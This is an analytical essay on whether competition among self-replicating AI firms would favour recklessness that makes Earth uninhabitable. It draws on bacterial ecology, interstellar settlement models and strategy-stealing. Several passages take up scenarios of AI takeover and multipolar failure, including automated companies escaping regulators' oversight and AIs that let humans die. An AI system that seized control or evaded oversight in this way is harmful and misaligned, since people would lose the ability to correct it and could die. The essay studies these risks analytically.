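In *Ecological suicide in microbes*, Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018) grew a species of *Paenibacillus*, a soil bacterium, in a medium with 1 percent glucose. As the bacteria multiplied, they released acids that lowered the pH from 7 to about 4, which is too acidic for them. Within 24 hours, Ratzke and colleagues could find no living cells. The bacteria survived with ten times as much buffer, a chemical that resists changes in pH. With an intermediate amount of buffer, populations that started small survived and populations that started large died.

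Anything that slowed the bacteria's growth could save them. Giving them less sugar worked, and so did moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt, all of which normally harm bacteria. A limit that slowed every AI firm equally might likewise keep the total damage below the lethal level.

Ratzke and colleagues then tested 21 strains, chosen from 119 soil bacteria, that strongly change the pH around them. Five of the 21 killed themselves when there was little buffer but survived when there was more. The share is probably lower among soil bacteria in general, since these were the strongest pH changers in the collection.

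The experiment demonstrates ecological self-destruction, but it doesn't show that the bacteria evolved toward it. Everything happened within a day, and nobody measured whether one inherited type was replacing another. Ratzke and colleagues speculate that evolution is responsible, because a cell that burns sugar quickly gains an advantage over one that burns it slowly, even though slower burning would benefit the population. Testing this would require mixing fast and slow acidifiers and measuring whether the fast ones become a larger share of the population before it dies out.

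There is even less evidence from wild populations. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that many ecological models produce evolutionary suicide but few researchers have looked for it in real populations. *Approaches to Macroevolution* mentions large bodies in mammals, self-fertilization in plants and asexual reproduction in animals as traits that may help individuals while making their species more likely to go extinct. Finding that a trait raises the risk of extinction is much weaker than finding a population that evolves until it can no longer survive. But a species that did so in the past would be gone, so the lack of living examples tells us little.

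### What keeps microbes restrained

Many microbes cooperate, even though cheaters should always have the advantage in a well-mixed population. Biologists have found several reasons, most of which involve the benefits of restraint returning to the microbes that practice it.

#### Distance

Abs and colleagues also simulated a grid of 100 patches. Dissolved carbon spread slowly between neighboring patches, and new cells could settle only in patches that were empty or newly cleared by a disturbance. Each strain therefore lived mostly on the output of its own enzymes. Patches whose strains made more enzyme grew faster and sent out more settlers. When carbon spread slowly, investment in enzymes evolved to about 20 percent. When carbon spread 100 times as fast, investment fell to 2 percent, and at still faster rates, selection drove it toward zero. If settlers could mix with the cells already in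 a patch, a strain that made even slightly less enzyme than the others would take over the whole grid.

In 2006, Kerr and co-authors reported that "rapacious" viruses that infect bacteria displaced "prudent" ones when they shared the same hosts, even though prudent viruses were more productive when alone. Prudent viruses dominated when the viruses could move only between nearby populations, but rapacious ones evolved when they could move anywhere.

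For AI firms, environmental damage that spreads widely is the equivalent of fast-spreading carbon. The heat from a data center on a small lake mostly stays in the lake and raises the owner's cooling bill, while carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere within a few years. Distance should therefore protect lakes better than it protects the climate.

#### Relatedness

Biologists often summarize the effect of relatedness with Hamilton's rule, under which selection favors helping when

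r·B > C

Here C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the recipient, and r is how closely the two are related. Copies of one AI firm are about as closely related as anything can be. If a chiller costs a firm $1 million and saves the data centers downstream $3 million, the firm's lineage gains as long as copies of the firm receive more than a third of the savings. So a river might stay fairly cool if one firm's descendants own nearly everything on it. But only benefits to the firm's own kind count, so the river's value to people who fish in it adds nothing to B.

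#### Bottlenecks

When only a few individuals start each new population, their descendants are closely related, and a population started by cheaters has nobody to exploit. Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, tested how much this helps cooperation. They took *Myxococcus* through ten rounds of growth, starvation, germination and hunting, and passed on either 1 percent or 15 percent of the cells each time.

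The tighter bottleneck, 1 percent, preserved only some kinds of cooperation. Bacteria from that treatment still made spores as well as their ancestors and grew better, but they hunted worse, and none of their tested spores germinated within four hours, whereas all those tested from the 15 percent treatment did. The 15 percent bottleneck also allowed poor spore makers to persist by exploiting good ones. Even so, bacteria from that treatment outperformed their ancestors over the whole life cycle, while those from the 1 percent treatment only matched their ancestors.

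This is weaker support for bottlenecks than it may seem. Even the 1 percent treatment passed on about 100,000 cells, which is not a small founding group. In the computer model that Kalathera and colleagues built to explain their results, the size of the bottleneck made no difference. The outcome depended on how much cooperation reduced the bacteria's fitness and how freely they shared its benefits. The safest conclusion is that bottlenecks can protect one form of restraint, possibly while weakening another.

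#### Policing

Cooperators can also suppress cheaters. Infection Control Today describes an experiment in which *Myxococcus* cooperators evolved over many rounds of starvation while repeatedly meeting the same cheater, which the researchers kept from evolving. According to *The Limits of Our Explanation*, this kind of constant exploitation produced cooperators that suppress the cheaters, perhaps with a toxin. In another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, cooperators release cyanide, which cheaters can't break down because they can't make the necessary enzyme.

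The cyanide works because it hurts only the cheats. Restrained AI firms would need a similarly selective weapon, such as control over chips or payments that they could deny to polluters. A general price war would hurt the restrained firms at least as much as their rivals.

Ratzke and colleagues mention *Burkholderia* species that avoid the problem by detecting how dense their population has become and changing their metabolism before they poison themselves. Mutants that have lost this ability kill their own populations, which is presumably why the ability persists.

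### Why reckless AI firms would not die out

Distance and bottlenecks protect restraint partly because reckless groups die out. Suppose bacteria live in many separate ponds, some restrained and some reckless. In each round, reckless bacteria take over 2 percent of the restrained ponds. Then 10 percent of the reckless ponds die out, and settlers from a randomly chosen surviving pond refill each empty one. Reckless bacteria win every contest within a pond, yet about 80 percent of the ponds stay restrained in the long run, because reckless ponds die out at a higher rate than restrained ponds are taken over.

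If the ponds were regions full of AI firms, and recklessness made a region uninhabitable for humans, the people there would die or leave. But the data centers would keep running, so no empty region would open up for restrained firms to settle. If unrestrained firms still took over 2 percent of the remaining restrained regions in each round, they would hold about half of those regions after 34 rounds and nearly all of them eventually. The takeover would be faster if unrestrained firms also used their higher growth to send out more copies.

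Among the 21 strains that Ratzke and colleagues tested, the best comparison for such firms is therefore a strain other than *Paenibacillus*, one that changed the pH in a way that helped its own growth. A neighbor that couldn't tolerate the new pH might die, and selection would not push the strain that caused the change to stop.

If heat, dust or a lack of cooling water eventually shut down the regions with the most reckless firms, selection would begin to favor some restraint, but only enough to keep the machines running, and probably only after the people were gone.

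Even firms that needed breathable air could not rely on this kind of correction for damage to the whole atmosphere. The correction requires many separate groups, so that some can fail while others survive to replace them. Earth has one atmosphere, so it is more like the single patch of soil than the grid of 100.

A government could replace the missing deaths by shutting down the firms in any region whose air or water became unsafe for humans, and giving their sites to firms from surviving regions. Recklessness would then again destroy the firms that practiced it. In the pond example, restraint survives as long as more than 2 percent of the reckless regions close in each round. The government would have to close regions faster than unrestrained firms spread, and be strong enough to enforce the closures against the fastest-growing firms in the economy.

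## Selection at a space frontier without property rights

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models settlers who land at a star, turn its resources into new ships, and move on before the damage matters to them. Bacteria that ruin their pond, by contrast, die with it because they can't leave. If nobody can enforce a claim to an unsettled star, selection favors the settlers who spread fastest, and looking after the places they leave behind gives them no advantage. Most of Earth is very different because governments can enforce laws against every firm there. But nobody owns the air, and AI firms that can work in space could eventually leave Earth too.

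### How seeds compete for oases

Hanson calls the ships seeds and the places worth settling oases. A seed lands at an empty oasis and grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. The first seed to arrive keeps the oasis, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim against ships moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped improving and that colonies want different things and make their own decisions.

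The model depends on one quantity, G, the number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next set of oases:

G = R(T − x/v) / (C·A)

- T is the length of a generation, from a seed's landing to the landing of its offspring.
- x is the distance the offspring fly and v is their speed, so the flight takes x/v.
- T − x/v is the time left for the colony to grow at its oasis before it launches.
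- R is what the colony has built up in that time, after paying for a launch site.
- C is the cost of each additional seed, which depends on how fast and how sturdy it is.
- A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the flight. It rises with distance, because seeds break down or hit dust.

R divided by C is the number of seeds launched, and dividing that by A gives the number that survive.

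Colonists at the leading edge of the expansion have the highest average speed, x/T, among those with G of at least 1. A lineage with G below 1 dies out. A lineage with G above 1 has seeds to spare, so it could move faster by launching earlier or aiming farther away. Eventually one does, and it becomes the new leading edge. This competition pushes G down to exactly 1, which means that on average only one seed from each oasis survives to settle another.

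In an illustration with invented numbers, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and nine out of ten are lost in every 10 light-years. Each colony aims its seeds as far as it can while still expecting one to survive.

| Years at the oasis | Seeds launched | Distance flown (light-years) | Years per generation | Average speed (fraction of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 0.333 |
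| 20 | 1,000 | 30 | 80 | 0.375 |
| 40 | 10,000 | 40 | 120 | 0.333 |

The colonists who stay 20 years win. Those who leave after 10 have too few seeds for a long jump, and those who stay 40 spend too long on growth that has already slowed. Hanson proves that if seeds face a constant risk per light-year, the leaders never launch until growth at their oasis has begun to slow.

If some colonists leave half of each oasis untouched, after 20 years they launch 500 seeds instead of 1,000. This shortens their jump to 27 light-years and lowers their average speed by only 2.7 percent. But by the time the leaders have covered 1,100 light-years, the restrained colonists are a whole jump behind, and the best oases ahead of them are taken. In the replicator equation, restrained firms with a small handicap can keep growing for a very long time, but at a frontier they soon have to live on what the leaders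 left behind.

### What happens to an oasis after the launch

G does not depend on the state of the oasis after the seeds have left. A colony that ruins its oasis is therefore as successful as one that preserves it, provided both launch the same seeds at the same time.

Hanson's 2008 chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* gives a plainer account for general readers. It compares the colonists to wild plants, which scatter thousands of seeds for each one that grows up. Life at the frontier is hard because any luxury uses resources that could have gone into faster growth or faster ships. Hanson estimates at least a 5 percent chance that the chapter's assumptions apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants a million years from now. That makes the scenario worth studying, but it is far from a forecast that the whole future will look like this.

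Colonists in a hurry ignore resources that take too long to use, so the frontier leaves some things intact. Hanson compares it to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. He suggests that such a wave could have passed through our part of the galaxy long ago and missed the Sun, which might explain why a survey of 230 nearby stars found no sign of anyone collecting even 1 percent of their light. But as Hanson recognizes, we would see the same thing if nobody had ever settled those stars, so the survey is hardly evidence for the model.

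In a mailing-list exchange in March 1998, Wei Dai suggested that regions might compete only at their borders and leave their interiors alone. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long. In his 2008 chapter, he is more hopeful about what happens after the wave has passed. A lineage can leave a few colonists behind and stay competitive, because this takes very little of its resources. Those colonists could rebuild their oasis, defend it against invaders with few resources, and resettle the empty oases nearby. Selection would have little influence on what they valued, so they might well be considerate. That would benefit later inhabitants, but not anyone who had needed the oasis to stay habitable during the race.

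### Whether selection would favor peaceful civilizations

Hanson was partly arguing against astronomers who expected selection to reward restraint. Michael Papagiannis wrote in 1984 that the huge distances between stars confine each civilization to limited resources. He expected civilizations that kept pursuing material growth to perish, and "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations" to fill the galaxy. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves soon after they invent sufficiently terrible weapons, so the ones that last long enough to settle the galaxy are the least likely to conquer it.

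These arguments are about selection among whole civilizations that cannot yet escape their own mistakes, like the bacteria in their ponds. Hanson's is about selection among lineages after some have escaped. Both could be right if they describe successive stages, but the first stage would have to remove nearly every aggressive lineage, because any that remained could start the race. Sagan and Newman recognized this, and required restraint of practically every state and individual in a surviving civilization. Avoiding a war seems unlikely to ensure restraint that widespread.

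*"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018) makes the same objection, comparing interstellar expansion to a tragedy of the commons that a single bad actor can set off. It also reports Sagan and Newman's tougher answer, that restrained civilizations would try to destroy any life that refused to limit itself. This might work, but the restrained civilizations would need weapons that could catch the fastest ships in the galaxy, so they would have to avoid falling far behind in growth.

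Another doubt is whether anyone would want to expand. Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, argues that interstellar travel will never be cheap and that expansion shouldn't be the default assumption. He may be right about most civilizations, but Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, point out that such arguments hold only if everyone capable of expanding is reluctant to do so. Enthusiasts, persecuted minorities and criminals might all want to leave, and a government might send out ships to get there before them.

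### Good intentions as cargo

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman argued, in answer to Hanson, that good values need not slow settlers down. He imagined two neighboring civilizations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the stars with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts value only growth. In his view, the Eudaimonians can behave exactly like Locusts until there is nowhere left to expand, and then start building the civilization they want.

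To do this, the Eudaimonians need to send their probes with instructions for what to do after the race. A self-replicating probe already carries an AI, star maps and a library of technology. The instructions might add a billionth to this data, and since data is a small part of the probe's mass, Shulman guesses that they might slow the probe by a trillionth. In the time the Locusts travel 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99 light-years and so arrive about four days later. Random delays from dust and uneven distances between stars would be much larger.

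If space were unlimited, even a speed advantage of one part in a trillion would eventually decide the race. But distant galaxies are receding from us faster and faster as the universe expands, and *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) puts the farthest reachable ones about 15 billion light-years away. If the two civilizations start 10 light-years apart, the Locusts must travel 10 trillion light-years to gain 10 light-years, which is roughly 650 times farther than anyone can go.

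Hanson agreed in a comment that this could work for settlers who control a large part of the frontier at the start and who wait until they have fallen too far behind to matter. He added that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. A probe's designers could probably build self-control into its software more easily than a human society could maintain it for a billion years.

Shulman also assumes that the intentions survive copying, since computers can detect and correct errors. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) objects that the machinery is harder to copy than the software. Each probe cuts, welds and weighs its parts with limited accuracy, so errors can build up over generations even if the software is copied perfectly. This is a good reason to doubt that probes can replicate forever, but it barely weakens Shulman's argument, because such errors affect Locusts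 equally and are more likely to break a Eudaimonian probe than to make it greedy.

Errors that do change behavior are more worrying. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) considers mutant probes that stop recognizing other probes as their own kind and start eating them. Probes might be designed to destroy themselves when they detect a serious error, as damaged cells do, but this safeguard can fail, as it does in cancer.

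The strategy works because the Eudaimonians lose nothing by using up a star system today if they can build happy societies elsewhere later. Humans, however, need clean air throughout the race. An AI firm that planned to restore Earth's climate after a century of unrestrained growth would match its rivals' speed, but it would kill everyone it meant to protect unless it kept them alive in sealed habitats.

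### Long jumps and few generations

Hanson's colonists jump from one nearby star to the next. In the illustration above, they would need more than 3,300 jumps to cross 100,000 light-years, about the width of our galaxy, which leaves plenty of time for selection to act.

Armstrong and Sandberg think settlers would aim much farther. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart in 31 years and use the material to surround the Sun with solar collectors. In the version powered by nuclear fusion, launchers then send two 15-ton probes toward each of about 760 million galaxies at 80 percent of the speed of light. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator. The launch uses as much energy as the Sun puts out in six hours. A replicator that arrives builds its own collectors and sends probes to all the stars in its galaxy, so nearly every star is two or three generations of replicators from the Solar System.

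Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that settlers would not tend to evolve toward wasting resources. For example, if reckless settlers started as half the population and gained 10 percent on restrained ones in each generation, they would make up only 57 percent after three generations, but almost 100 percent after 3,300. Central control would also be easier, because the founders would choose the instructions for almost everyone.

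The plan is sensitive to its assumptions. If large dust particles were ten times as common between galaxies, it would be hard to get beyond the nearest galaxies. With a 500-ton replicator, the fusion version would need 11,400 years of sunlight instead of six hours. That is still short compared with the journey, so the number of generations might stay small even if the founders needed far more energy.

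With few generations, there is little evolution, but groups still compete over who launches. Sandberg analyzed a race between two groups that start from the same place. If each can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources takes everything, because it can send the same probes to the same targets slightly faster. A poorer group can win by surprise or by building up its resources first. In one example, the richer group has 80 percent of a solar system's resources and uses them to reach a destination 200 light-years away in 240 years. The other group would need 361 years if it launched immediately, but it can arrive in 214 if it first harvests nearby stars.

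Rivals who understood this would start with the closest resources, which for AI firms are those of the solar system, including Earth. The essay *how to make the future better* warns that the solar system's resources could give a country or company perhaps a billion times more energy and turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority. The competition that matters most to humans might therefore be over before the first probe leaves for another star.

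### How much a race for speed would burn

Hanson does not estimate in either account what fraction of all resources the race would waste. Some people think it would waste nearly all of them, because the energy needed to accelerate a ship grows without limit as it approaches the speed of light, and each side always wants to go a little faster than the other. Others reply that the gains from extra speed become trivial long before the energy runs out.

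The example below uses Sandberg's formula for a probe that must carry enough fuel to stop and has an engine as efficient as physics allows. The energy is measured in kilograms of matter converted entirely into energy.

| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Launch energy per kilogram of payload | Years to cross 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.6 kg | 111,111 |
| 0.99 | 86 kg | 101,010 |
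| 0.999 | 955 kg | 100,100 |
| 0.9999 | 9,860 kg | 100,010 |

Each additional nine takes at least ten times as much energy as the one before and saves about a tenth as much time. But even at the speed in the last row, sending a 30-gram replicator to each of the galaxy's roughly 250 billion stars would take less than five hours of the Sun's output, if nothing were lost on the way.

At very high speeds, a speck of dust hits like a bomb and thin gas becomes intense radiation. Sandberg calculates that a one-meter cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7 percent of the speed of light. Because limits like these rule out extra speed no matter how many resources settlers have, he expects them to use only a very small part of the resources within their reach to go faster.

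Groups could still waste resources on extra probes. Once everyone's probes fly at the same top speed, a group can improve its chances only by sending more of them, which Sandberg compares to buying lottery tickets. In a standard economic model of such contests, each contender's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Two equal contenders then spend half the value of the prize between them, and ten spend 90 percent of it. These totals stay the same even if each probe takes few resources to build, because the contenders build more probes.

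Settlers might not be able to burn that much in time. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so settlers who could use only the starlight available during a race of 100,000 years would use about a hundred-thousandth of the star's lifetime output. They could use far more if they could quickly convert the star's mass into energy. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) calls the size of this waste unclear, which seems right. Hanson's argument that settlers would neglect what they leave behind is much stronger than the claim that they would burn most of the universe.

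### Enforcing rules across light-years

Hanson's chapter explains why coordination would work near Earth and fail at the frontier. While the home economy is still growing and improving its technology, it can send later, better ships to overrun anyone who breaks the rules. Once technology stops improving, the ships sent to enforce the rules are no better than the rule-breakers' ships, which have a head start. If enough settlers with different goals have left by then, threats and rewards from home no longer affect them, so the rules have to be in place before the race begins.

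Forethought proposes putting a very capable AI on every probe that leaves the solar system. The AI would let the colonists govern themselves but stop them from racing wastefully, seizing other people's stars or launching probes without a copy of it. The proposal depends on the same accurate copying that Shulman relies on to preserve good intentions. It would also fix some laws in place for a very long time, and a flaw shared by all the copies could endanger every colony at once. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only those few rules.

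### Which assumptions hold on Earth

Light takes less than a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth, so a firm on Earth can't outrun the law, though an AI firm might grow too powerful for the law to control if it doubled several times while a court considered its case. A government can find a firm that has seized a valley and return the valley to its owner, and other firms can refuse to trade with the thief for years afterward. Arriving first is rarely enough to acquire land. Hanson's model is therefore a poor guide to how AI firms would treat farms, factories or anything else with an owner.

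The space frontier is a better guide to the air, whose limited capacity to carry away heat and pollution goes to whoever uses it first. But every chimney stands in a country whose government could shut it down. Governments lack a rule they all accept, which is a political problem and much easier to solve than a limit set by the speed of light. Similarly, a navy could reach a data center floating on the open ocean, even outside every country's waters.

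Orbits and asteroids come closest to Hanson's oases. The Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to appropriate them, but Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes how lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers private companies and whether a company may keep what it digs up. If companies can't own a site but can keep whatever they remove, they have an incentive to extract it quickly rather than leave any for later. Silverstein and Panda's *Space Is a Great Commons. It's Time to Treat It as Such* (2021) warns that poor management of Earth's orbits already exposes satellite operators to collisions and debris. But the debris hits the operators' own satellites, so they share an interest in better rules.

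The solar system is small enough to police, since light reaches Neptune in about four hours. But firms that can run on asteroid material and sunlight could leave behind the damage they did to Earth, as Hanson's colonists do. His result about waiting for growth to slow concerns departures from a whole star system, but similar reasoning would keep AI firms on Earth until a data center in orbit paid better than another one here. By then they might have overheated the planet. A government that controlled the launch sites could require a deposit against that damage before a firm built anything, as many governments do with mines. Collecting the money after the firm had moved its machines into space would be much harder.

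## Whether restrained agents can match the growth of unrestrained ones

Any agent whose goals can wait could, like Shulman's Eudaimonians, grow as fast as the Locusts and pursue those goals later, so selection would put no pressure on its values. Keeping the air breathable can't wait, but an AI firm can still postpone some kinds of restraint for longer than one might expect. Sealed shelters, for example, could keep humans alive after the planet became uninhabitable.

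### Copying a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that AI with goals humans don't share controls 1 percent of the world's resources, and humans control the rest. If the humans split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, by symmetry each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI, leaving humans with roughly 99 percent of the influence over the future.

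The strategy-stealing assumption is that, for any strategy an AI could use to shape the long-run future, humans with similar resources have a matching strategy that wins them about as much "flexible influence," meaning power they can later use for any purpose. The name comes from an argument in game theory. In tic-tac-toe, an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

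If the assumption held for AI firms, a firm that wanted to fill the world with gardens would build the same data centers as one that wanted to fill it with paperclips. They would differ only in what they did at the end. The restraint cost, c, would be zero, and premise 4 would fail.

Christiano meant the assumption as a step in other arguments, but in the discussion under his post, Wei Dai suggested treating it as a goal to work toward. Dai doubted that people could copy strategies too subtle for them to understand, and argued that an AI that deferred to its owner's mistakes would lose to one without such an owner. Christiano answered that owners needn't choose the strategy themselves, because they could ask a very capable AI to gather resources and leave them in control. This seems right for an owner who wants only influence, but an owner who insists on approving every building site would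 still fall behind.

### Races that everyone would stop, and rivals that would not

Carlsmith distinguishes negative-sum races from another problem that people often confuse with them. In a negative-sum race, competition leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative. For example, two countries that build huge arsenals against each other would both prefer small ones, so each has a reason to sign a treaty, though the treaty may be hard to enforce.

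The other problem is that a rival's values can give it an advantage. Suppose that burning up a galaxy's resources lets settlers reach the next galaxy 1 percent faster. A paperclip maker and a gardener would both lose most of what they wanted from the galaxy, so they could agree not to do it. A locust, which only wants to spread, would refuse because it has no other use for the galaxy.

A locust might still accept payment in something that helps it grow, such as chips. But paying locusts makes the handicap worse. Suppose restrained firms pay for their rivals' chillers as well as their own, and both groups start with an output of 1. The rivals grow at the full rate g, and the restrained firms' output is

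A = 2·e^(g(1 − c)t) − e^(gt)

This reaches zero after 1/c doublings of the rivals, so at c = 10 percent the restrained firms run out of money after ten doublings. At c = 1 percent they would last for 100 doublings, more than the 44 that the Sun's output allows. Bribing locusts is therefore realistic only where restraint costs little.

Carlsmith also lists several other ways in which good values could be a handicap. The examples in the second column are illustrations.

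| Possible handicap | Example for a firm that protects habitability |
|---|---|
| Moral rules | It won't bribe an inspector, but its rival will |
| Objecting to harm that the best strategy causes | The cheapest site is a field that feeds a town |
| Having to protect frail biological humans | People die at temperatures that its machines could tolerate |
| Caring whether successors share its values | It tests every new copy before releasing it |
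| Values that are harder to argue for | Cheap power wins more votes than a cooler planet in 50 years |
| Thinking before acting | It waits for a study of the aquifer |

A firm with something fragile to protect can lose even if it has the same options as its rival. Suppose a restrained firm and a reckless one both want a region. Either can attack, with a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of ruining the region. If neither attacks, a coin toss decides who gets it. The reckless firm values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. The restrained firm also values winning at 3 and ruin at 0, but it values losing an intact region at 2, because the people there would survive for a while.

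The restrained firm moves first. Attacking is worth 1.8 to it on average. Waiting is worth only 1.2, because the reckless firm would then attack, preferring 1.8 to the 1.5 it expects from the coin toss. Conceding is worth 2, so the restrained firm concedes. The symmetry behind strategy-stealing breaks down here because the game is no longer zero-sum.

Carlsmith admits that choosing locusts as the rival is a little unfair, since almost any values would lose to some imaginable opponent. Locusts may never appear, but selection among self-copying firms favors whatever grows fastest, so it is more likely than a random search to produce something close to one. A firm also doesn't need to be a pure locust to have an advantage; the firm with the second data center on the river only had to be indifferent to the fish.

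### Why habitability cannot wait

Carlsmith distinguishes labor, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard, the guard supplies the labor, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents value. The children don't have to be strong, but the guard can't leave them alone for ten years to earn more money and then come back to protect them.

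A firm can postpone some goals, such as building concert halls, until the race is over. But it has to protect existing people throughout the race, and matching a rival's growth may require the damage it wants to prevent.

Matching the rival's growth also doesn't stop the rival from causing damage. In Christiano's example, humans might be satisfied with 99 percent of the universe. But if the unrestrained 1 percent of an economy kept doubling while everyone else released no heat on Earth, it would reach any given level of warming less than seven doublings later than if the whole economy were unrestrained.

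*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, an essay from 2021, tells a story in which ordinary companies cause this kind of harm. Software takes over management and then engineering. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, too quickly for regulators to follow, and countries that loosen their rules boom. Goods become so cheap that it is hard to prove in court that the companies do harm. Eventually the companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't. In other versions, software replaces the engineers before the managers, or the banks automate themselves, with the same ending.

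One could object that a company loyal to its shareholders would notice that they were running out of air and work as hard to secure oxygen as to build factories. This is a good objection if the shareholders are still giving instructions. But a board that wants to keep up with its rivals may have told its automated chief executive to stop asking for approval, even though every board would prefer that they all slow down. Human shareholders could end this negative-sum race with a common rule. If the companies had come to value production for its own sake, the rule would have to be imposed on them.

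### Ways to postpone or avoid restraint

#### Waiting until the damage becomes dangerous

Restrained firms can put off limiting their heat. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, six doublings of present energy use would warm the planet by less than 1 °C. Restrained firms could grow as fast as their rivals during those doublings, then use their undiminished share of the economy to enforce a limit. If they started with half the economy and c was 10 percent, holding back from the start would reduce their share to 40 percent by the time they needed to enforce it.

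This is the most useful form of strategy-stealing for habitability, but the firms would have to stop in time. Three more doublings would bring the warming to about 6 °C. That would take 75 years if energy use doubled every 25 years, and three months if it doubled every month. The plan also can't save a field that the first data center is built on, and it works badly for carbon dioxide, which stays in the air long after a firm stops emitting it.

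#### Growing elsewhere

A firm could put its new machines in orbit instead of on Earth, but this is another form of restraint until orbit becomes cheaper than land. Restrained firms could build wherever is cheapest and move to orbit when the heat on Earth became dangerous, but they would then have to abandon equipment on Earth that still made money.

A one-time delay sets a restrained agent back less than permanently slower growth does. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. This delay would be negligible for AIs that had already taken over and could work together.

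For firms in a race, the loss from waiting depends on how fast they grow. If firms double every year, one that waits a month will be about 6 percent smaller than a rival that doesn't. If they double every month, it will be half the size. The percentage gap doesn't keep widening, as it would if restraint continually slowed the firm's growth, but the rival may use its lead to claim the best sites. Redwood Research therefore treats an uncoordinated race as an exception, in which AIs that cared slightly about humans might still let them die.

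#### Storing people instead of protecting the planet

Redwood Research ranks the options by how much AIs would have to give up. Preserving the Earth would require the most, keeping people alive in shelters less, and scanning their brains and running them as software the least, at perhaps a trillionth of all the resources that AIs could eventually reach. Redwood counts scanning as survival only if the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection.

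Shelters for humans would take more energy than the world uses now, but might later take only a small share of the total. If crops grown under lamps turned 1 percent of the electricity into food, feeding eight billion people, whose bodies use 800 gigawatts, would take 80 terawatts, four times the world's present energy use. After energy use had doubled ten times, it would take only 0.4 percent of the energy that firms used. The amount needed would stay about the same as the economy grew, unless the human population grew too, so restrained firms could keep supplying it without shrinking to a negligible share of the economy.

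This seriously challenges the conclusion that humans would die out, although it doesn't save the biosphere. Besides supplying the energy, someone would have to build sealed homes for eight billion people before the heat became lethal, and anyone left outside would die. The survivors would depend on whoever owned the shelters for air.

Frozen embryos or a library of genomes would cost far less, but they could save only the species, since everyone now alive would still die. Someone would also have to raise the children and rebuild the ecosystems that people and other animals had lived in.

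#### Paying for restoration

Some environmental damage can be reversed. If a data center stops releasing hot water into a river, the river cools, and someone can restock it with fish from elsewhere. A firm could reasonably spend five years warming a river that nobody depends on and pay for the repairs from its later profits. This works when the damage can be undone, kills nobody first, and is cheaper to repair than to prevent. Repair is unlikely to stay cheaper once every similar river has lost its fish, because none will be left for restocking.

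Some promises require living humans for another reason. A firm might plan to gather resources now and later use them however humanity wants, but if humanity no longer existed, the firm would have to guess what humanity would have wanted.

### Whether competition would produce better values

In a keynote talk in December 2025, Beren Millidge argued that fierce competition needn't destroy what people value, since it created many of those values. Plankton live under Malthusian conditions in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no super-plankton has replaced all the others. An organism has a limited energy budget, so it can't be the best at everything. When one species becomes common, others evolve to exploit or resist it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

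Millidge thinks human kindness has a similar origin, because people who cooperate beat people who fight alone, and anger helps a group punish members who cheat. He thinks slack mostly lets traits drift away from what works. Hanson disagrees, and thinks spare wealth lets people be more charitable and moral.

According to Millidge, cooperation evolves only under certain conditions. The agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can defeat any one of them. They must be able to gain from dealing with each other, meet repeatedly, remember who cheated, and communicate well. They also can't be so clever that they always know when cheating will benefit them, or they would have no need for general rules such as "don't steal." AIs might meet some of these conditions better than humans do, since they could exchange thoughts directly, remember everything, and inspect each other's code.

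Most respondents to the talk accepted that AIs might cooperate with each other but doubted that they would include humans. One pointed out that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another noted how humans have treated other species. During the discussion, the claim narrowed to the idea that competition can produce goodness, but the cooperation it produces doesn't have to involve humans.

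I think the replies are right about habitability. Humans and AI firms would fail the condition of equal power first, and then perhaps the condition that both sides gain. A firm that heats the air doesn't cheat the other members of a coalition of machines, so they have no reason to punish it. Plankton offer little reassurance, because a lineage can become diverse even after poisoning other organisms. More than two billion years ago, photosynthesizing microbes, whose descendants are now very diverse, began to fill the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to many of the organisms around them.

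Frequency-dependent selection could keep some restrained firms in business. As an illustration, suppose a few customers pay extra for clean production, and the fewer restrained firms there are, the more each earns from them. If this adds a fraction b(1 − x) to a restrained firm's growth, where x is the restrained share of the economy, that share settles at

x = 1 − c/b

If c is 10 percent, half the economy remains restrained when b is 20 percent, but only 9 percent of it does when b is 11 percent. In both cases, the unrestrained firms can keep growing and heating the planet.

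Millidge advises making as many AIs as possible share human values, so that they can band together against the few that don't. Such a coalition would need enough power to enforce limits on other firms. Its members would also have to care about people for their own sake, since a firm that cools a river only for the benefits of cooperation will stop when those benefits end.

### Whether values and competition come apart

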